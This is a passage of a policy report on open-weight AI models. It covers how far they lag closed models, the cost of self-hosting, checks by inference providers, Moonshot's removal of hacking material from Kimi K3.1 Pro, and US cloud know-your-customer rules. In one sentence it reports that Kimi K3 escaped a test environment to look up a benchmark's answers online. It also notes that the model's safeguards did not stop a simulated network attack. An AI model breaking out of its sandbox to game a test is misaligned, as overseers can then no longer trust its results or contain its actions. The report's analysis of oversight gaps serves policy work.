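| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (2026) | US | 175 days |

The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337 on the index, while Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on sale, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. A company that uses open-weight models but refuses Chinese ones therefore gives up about three months of progress.

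Austin estimates that open models are six to ten months behind closed ones, which fits the American models that AT&T uses better than it fits Kimi. AT&T's rule, based on this lag, is that an open model should be able to take over any task for which the company has used a closed model for more than a year, perhaps with a reworded prompt. Such tasks account for about a quarter of AT&T's tokens.

Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so his figures measure the gap between products, not between laboratories. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also warn against judging all past models by a single set of tests, because each test reflects what was difficult when it was written.

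A general score is a particularly poor guide to a model's hacking ability. The British and American government testing institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network in a sequence of 32 steps. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 had been only about three months behind on Raschka's general index. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, so anyone with a copy could use what hacking ability it had.

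### When self-hosting is cheaper than renting

Companies that want the best open-weight models face a practical obstacle, because these models are enormous. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Compressed to 4 bits each, or half a byte, they take up:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

For the model to answer at a useful speed, its weights have to fit in the fast memory attached to AI chips. The server also needs spare memory for the text of every conversation in progress. The table compares the model with standard Nvidia servers, which hold eight chips each.

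| Chips in the server | Total fast memory | Servers needed for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.64 TB | 3 |
| H200 | 1.13 TB | 2 |
| B200 | 1.44 TB | 2, since the weights would nearly fill one |
| B300 | about 2.3 TB | 1 |

Whether a firm should run such a server depends mainly on how much it will use it. Moonshot announced API prices for Kimi K3 of $3 per million fresh input tokens, $0.30 for cached ones and $15 for output, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Suppose a firm's agents mostly reread old text, so that 80% of its tokens are cached, 18% are fresh input and 2% are output. A million tokens then cost:

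0.80 × $0.30 + 0.18 × $3 + 0.02 × $15 = $1.08

Now suppose the firm hosts the model itself on two rented B300 servers, so it has a spare if one fails. The costs are assumptions for illustration. At $50 an hour each, the servers cost $2,400 a day. Three engineers at $250,000 a year each add about $2,050, bringing the total to $4,450 a day. Dividing this by $1.08 per million tokens gives about 4.1 billion tokens a day, above which self-hosting is cheaper.

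A firm that uses 100 million tokens a day would pay $108 a day to rent the model and about 40 times as much to host it. AT&T uses some 18 billion open-weight tokens a day, which is well above the threshold where hosting becomes cheaper, if it sends enough of them to a single large model. The threshold depends on the kind of work. If a tenth of the tokens were output and none of the rest were cached, the average price would be $4.20 per million tokens and the threshold would fall to about 1.1 billion tokens a day. If another provider sold the model at half Moonshot's price, the threshold would double.

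The calculation also assumes that two servers can handle the load. At 4.1 billion tokens a day, the pair would have to generate about 950 tokens a second around the clock. Traffic at most firms peaks in working hours, so those firms would need more servers, which would sit idle overnight.

An inference provider can fill those idle hours with other customers' requests. It also uses busy servers more efficiently. The chips have to read a large amount of weight data from memory to produce each new token, and they can use much of the same data for many customers' requests at once, so the cost per token falls as traffic rises. Fireworks handles nearly 900 times as many tokens a day as AT&T. Cloutier and colleagues point out that Fireworks' volume is also twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, though OpenAI's traffic has probably grown since then.

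Renting also addresses some of the distrust of Chinese developers. According to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), some users download Chinese models, but many pay hosting companies such as Featherless to run them so that their data stays in the United States. This keeps customers' text from developers such as Moonshot or DeepSeek, but it doesn't remove any bias or hidden flaw in the weights.

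### What inference providers check

When a company rents an open-weight model, a provider still handles its requests but may not examine them. Fireworks, for example, normally keeps no text, while Amazon's Bedrock, which also offers open-weight models, checks for abuse. The same harmful request to the same model might therefore be checked at one provider and not at another.

The host's terms and the model's licence can both forbid harmful uses. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a restrictive licence, which it can enforce against a company it can identify, but the licence won't stop someone who is already willing to break the law. A host that does not look at requests is unlikely to notice that a customer has broken its terms unless a victim complains.

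Hosts also have less reason than developers to verify who their customers are. Anthropic can ask for identity documents before it grants access to Mythos because nobody else can supply the model. If one host asked the same of people who wanted Kimi K3, they could use another host that didn't. OpenRouter alone has 131 inference providers. A payment card gives the host a name, but distillers used stolen cards to open accounts with Anthropic. When a request comes through a gateway, the host may see only the gateway's account.

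Hosts could still do much more than they do now, such as running the same kinds of classifier as Anthropic and OpenAI and sharing warnings about customers they have banned. But a host that paid for these checks would have to compete on price with others selling the same model. Voluntary checks are therefore likely to remain uneven unless large customers start to demand them.

### Small models on ordinary machines

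Most open-weight models are far smaller than Kimi K3. Sizes range from less than 1 billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). At 4 bits per parameter, OTel 2.0, which has 31 billion parameters, takes up about 15.5 gigabytes, roughly a ninetieth of what Kimi K3 needs. It would fit on a single high-end gaming graphics card or a well-equipped laptop. A model with 1 billion parameters takes up half a gigabyte and can run on a phone.

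The break-even calculation is very different for these models because the user may already own the machine. There is no server to rent, and the model works without an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal. Working offline makes the model useful in remote fields, but it also means that no outsider can monitor it.

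As a developer, AT&T cannot tell from download counts who is running the OTel models or what they are doing with them. Austin told Fierce Network that OTel 1.0 had about 28 million downloads and OTel 2.0 about 5 million. Automated systems often download the same model repeatedly, so the number of users is probably much lower.

The danger depends on what a small model can do. Writing a convincing fraudulent email takes much less ability than breaking into a well-defended network, so oversight through hosted APIs will fail for email fraud long before it fails for the most advanced hacking. For now, someone who wants to run the strongest open-weight model at a useful speed usually has to rent either the model or the machines, and both leave a billing record. An attacker can avoid renting by running the model on hacked cloud machines, as one China-linked group did.

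### Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to make a model less dangerous before anyone downloads it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable model, which has about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot did this so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. The earlier Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August, when it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

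*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal had a modest effect. The released model failed 19% of tasks, twice the uncut version's 9.5%. But it kept 48 of the 57 percentage points that the uncut version had gained over Kimi K3, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw mostly requires understanding and writing code, and Moonshot did not want to make the model worse at that. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a point below Claude Opus 5.5.

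The safeguard works on every copy of the model, including those on machines that no provider can monitor. It doesn't require anyone to read customers' text or check their identity, and an attacker cannot get around it by opening another account. It also differs from training a model to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the underlying ability in place for anyone who removes the refusals. To get the ability that K3.1 Pro lacks, someone would have to supply the training that Moonshot left out.

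However, anyone with the right data and enough computing power could do that, and Moonshot would have no way of knowing. An attacker could more easily download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on the same test. The cuts would protect people better if every leading open-weight developer made them.

The limits on K3.1 Pro's abilities also affect defenders as much as attackers. Anthropic can block a risky request from a stranger and allow it from a security team it has vetted, but K3.1 Pro's ability is equally reduced for everyone. A hospital that runs the model to test its own network also gets the 81% version.

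Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its apps and API from 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. During those 12 days, it could watch how people used the model and could still have decided not to publish the weights. If researchers now find that K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than Moonshot's test suggested, Moonshot can release a safer version but cannot withdraw the weights it has already published.

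## The US proposal to make cloud providers identify their customers

Someone who self-hosts one of the largest open-weight models usually rents the machines from a cloud company, which cannot read the requests but has the customer's payment details. In 2024 the US government proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed adapting banks' know-your-customer rules for companies that rent out computing power in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They were mainly concerned with the training of AI models. The US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet.

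Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals. A cloud company can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, whereas the US cannot take back a chip it has exported. A ban might also push Chinese customers towards suppliers that the US cannot observe. They preferred to have cloud companies identify their largest customers and to require a licence to serve those on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions.

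The checks would start at a set number of computing operations, initially about as many as it took to train GPT-4. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they can work out a customer's total from their own bills without looking at the customer's data:

operations = chips × hours × operations per chip per hour

The company would get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because customers who train leading models use far more computing power than almost anyone else.

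A customer above the threshold would have to name its directors and beneficial owners and describe its project in general terms. The cloud company would check the names against government registers, watch for usage that did not match the description, and report high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs would include unclear funding or a request for much more computing power than the leading models needed. Egan and Heim add that checking whether a customer is a real legal entity could stop an AI system from renting machines to copy itself.

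An AI developer could divide a project among several cloud companies, much as bank customers split up cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called *structuring*. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reports then rose sharply, and so did structuring. To detect a divided AI project, cloud companies would have to compare customers, which competition law may restrict. *Private set intersection* would let two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

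### The Commerce Department's 2024 rule

In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, published a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). It would require US cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those on free trials, however little computing they used and whether or not they used AI.

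The rule covered *infrastructure as a service*, which means renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. American resellers had the same duties as the cloud companies. Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies did not count as US providers.

The proposed rule treated citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the United States as US persons. Cloud companies would not have to verify these customers in the same way as foreign customers, but would have to make reasonable efforts to check that customers who claimed to be US persons were.

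The cloud company would collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment. It would also record the network addresses from which the customer used the account, with the date and time. If the customer was a company, its beneficial owners would have to give the same information. The cloud company could choose how to verify this information, as long as it reached a reasonable belief about who the customer was. It would need procedures for refusing, restricting or closing accounts when it could not verify the customer's identity. It would keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account.

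A cloud company would also have to tell the department when it knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer. The department planned to define the technical conditions later. The executive order behind this duty had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure that state laws now use to define frontier developers.

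Foreign resellers would have to check their own customers and report large training runs to the American company that supplied them. If the supplier had evidence that a reseller was not doing the checks, it would have to act, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem. These duties might work for an established local reseller that wants to keep its contract. They would do less about hidden resellers, like the ones that gave Chinese companies access to Claude, because the supplier would not know they were resellers.

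### How the rule lost part of its legal basis

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The rule rested on two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, required the Department of Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers. Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed in October 2023, added the reports on training and the requirement that foreign resellers verify their customers.

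On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had told the department to require training reports. He left in place his own order, which supports basic identity checks. Those checks matter more than the training reports for someone who runs a finished open-weight model.

### Remote access to chips

Since then, Congress and the department have concentrated on Chinese companies that rent American chips. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would let the government extend existing export controls to remote use of American goods, software or technology if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Latham & Watkins reported that the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still moving through Congress on 30 July,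 according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

The bill would not itself require identity checks, but a cloud company could hardly obey limits on foreign customers without knowing who its customers were. Because the bill covers software as well as chips, it could also give the department a stronger legal basis for an order like the one that shut down Fable 5. When the bill's sponsors introduced the Senate version, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) said that the department had "no authority to require a license" for foreign access to advanced chips through the cloud.

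A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would require less of cloud companies. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it on 26 June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). These reports would depend on companies looking for misuse.

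The department issued an interim rule without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they risk losing access to further exports.

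The November rule is therefore a form of KYC for overseas data centres, which the 2024 proposal largely left out. It covers running models as well as training them. But it depends on where a customer's company has its headquarters, so a European criminal with no Chinese connection could rent the same machines freely.

The rule's limit is also too high to affect most people who run a single model. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies above 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 manages about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the limit is equivalent to:

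12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

Kimi K3 needs three H100 servers, or 24 chips, so a data centre could run about 30 copies of it for Chinese companies without a licence. Linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by dividing its chips among them.

The table compares how each measure would treat a foreign hacker who rents three American servers to run Kimi K3.

| Measure | Main requirement or power | Effect on the hacker | Status |
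|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal | Checks on customers with enough computing power to train a leading model | None, because the hacker uses too little | Research proposal |
| 2024 rule | Identity checks on all foreign customers, and reports on large training runs | Identity check, but no training report | Never finalised |
| Remote Access Security Act | Power to restrict remote use of controlled technology | Depends on the rules the department writes | Passed by the House; before the Senate at the end of July |
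| Cloud Security Act | Voluntary reports by cloud companies | A report only if the company becomes suspicious | Introduced in June |
| November 2026 rule | Licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve companies from certain countries | None, because the servers are in the US | In force |

### What a cloud company could learn

If the hacker used the model to break into a hospital, and the attack came directly from the rented servers, the hospital's records would contain a network address belonging to the cloud company. Under the 2024 rule, investigators could ask the company who had rented those servers and get the customer's verified name, payment details and the network addresses they had signed in from. At present, cloud companies normally require an email address and a means of payment but have no common standard for anything else, as the department learned when it consulted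 the industry in 2021.

The record would not show what the hacker had asked Kimi K3, or whether the model had carried out most of the attack. The cloud company would probably learn of it from the hospital.

The company would know how many hours the customer's three servers ran. Egan and Heim suggest that the type of cluster and the way its chips connect could help distinguish training a model from everyday use, but these clues would work best for very large training runs. A customer could use three busy servers to answer a law firm's questions, run a cyberattack on a hospital or simulate the weather. If the customer used confidential computing, the company could not inspect the work itself.

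A training threshold would almost certainly never apply to this customer. With all 24 chips running at full speed, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take:

10²⁶ / (24 × 989 trillion) ≈ 4.2 billion seconds, or more than 130 years

Egan and Heim say their proposal does not cover the computing power used to run models, though they suggest that overseeing it could be useful later. This omission was reasonable in 2023, because nearly all the most capable models were closed and their developers could monitor them. A scheme that checks only the companies training models now misses much of the danger, because a hacker can download a model such as Kimi K3.

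The 2024 rule's basic identity check would still apply to the hacker, but a capable one could get around it by having an American accomplice open the account, using a stolen identity, or breaking into someone else's machines. Egan and Heim recommend combining the two approaches, with light checks for all cloud customers and detailed ones for those near the training threshold.

Neither approach covers machines that the user owns. Egan and Heim leave open extending their scheme to chip sellers and companies' own data centres, but they think this would probably need new legal authority. This extension could help control server-sized models but would work poorly for those that run on ordinary computers.

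Foreign cloud providers are the other large gap. A hacker unwilling to show identification could rent from a Chinese or European company instead. The November rule puts some pressure on overseas data centres because they need American chips, but it does not require them to identify every customer.

### Objections from industry and on civil-liberties grounds

Several of the 21 responses to the department's 2021 consultation warned that identity checks would be expensive. In 2024, the department estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide partly because the department did not know how many companies resell cloud services, so the rule might affect anywhere from 25 to 1,837 businesses. It estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes on average to identify a customer, verify the information and record it. At that rate, checking 100,000 foreign customers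 would take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for around 17 people.

The department responded by letting each company design checks to suit its size and risks. American resellers could adopt their supplier's procedures, and a company with a good enough programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. Egan and Heim's threshold would cost less because it would affect only a few very large customers. They estimated in 2023 that only a handful of models had used enough computing power to qualify.

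Some respondents said that determined attackers would evade the checks, and others said that foreign customers would move to foreign suppliers. Both objections seem right for some customers. The checks could still slow an attack and leave investigators with more evidence, since a false identity may be linked to a real payment method or network address. To address the loss of customers, Egan and Heim propose that the US persuade allies to adopt similar rules, as governments have done for banks. Until allies do, an American cloud company would bear costs that its foreign competitors avoid.

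Restrictions on remote access also conflict with the cloud industry's view that renting out computing power is not an export. Companies have designed their compliance systems around that view for nearly 20 years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls some of the November rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". Supporters of tighter controls reply that restricting sales achieves little if a buyer can rent the same chips, and Gottheimer complained of adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy".

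The 2024 proposal also raises a civil-liberties problem because it covers much more than AI, including ordinary web servers and proxy services. A dissident in exile who rented an American server for a website would have to give a home address, and the cloud company would have to log when and from where the dissident signed in. A hacker or a foreign intelligence service might steal those records.

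The department proposed protecting the records with measures such as encryption and limiting access to employees who needed it. It also dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers, which it considered unnecessary and too burdensome. These safeguards would reduce the risk of theft, but one stated purpose of keeping the records is to make them available to law enforcement.

The high threshold in Egan and Heim's scheme would exempt the dissident, but also the hacker with three servers. A better compromise might be to check everyone who rents advanced AI chips, however few, and nobody who rents ordinary servers. Anyone running Kimi K3 at a useful speed would then have to show identification, but most people with a website would not. The checks would still burden researchers and small companies that rent AI chips.

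### Inference providers and gateways

The 2024 rule would probably not apply when a company rents Kimi K3 through an API. It covers services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", but an inference provider's customer normally sends text to a model that the provider has already loaded. In the 2021 consultation, some respondents asked the department to exclude more ready-made cloud services like this.

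Under the proposed rule, a foreign customer who rented bare machines to run Kimi K3 would have to prove their identity to a company that could not read their requests. The same customer could use Kimi K3 without an identity check through an inference provider, which handles every request. The rule would also leave identity checks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own APIs voluntary.

The Remote Access Security Act may have a similar gap. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly and recommends a broader definition. That could give the department more power over companies between the chip and the final user, but whether it covered model APIs would depend on the wording. Even if it did, the bill would be meant to control foreign access, not to monitor what customers do with models.

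The simplest way to cover inference providers would be to give them the same identification duties as cloud companies. If every American host had to ask for identification, none of them could win customers from the others by skipping the check.

Gateways would need their own rule because the inference provider may see only the gateway's account. That rule could follow the 2024 rule's treatment of foreign resellers. An inference provider would be allowed to accept a gateway's traffic only if the gateway verified its customers and kept records, and would have to stop serving a gateway that refused. Investigators could then trace a request from the provider through the gateway to the customer, and the provider would not have to hold every customer's identity documents.

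Providers could be required to identify their customers and still offer zero data retention. Requiring them to look for misuse would cost more and be more intrusive, even if they used only live classifiers and stored nothing. A provider that checked identities but ran no classifiers could name the customer to investigators after an attack, but would be unlikely to notice the attack.
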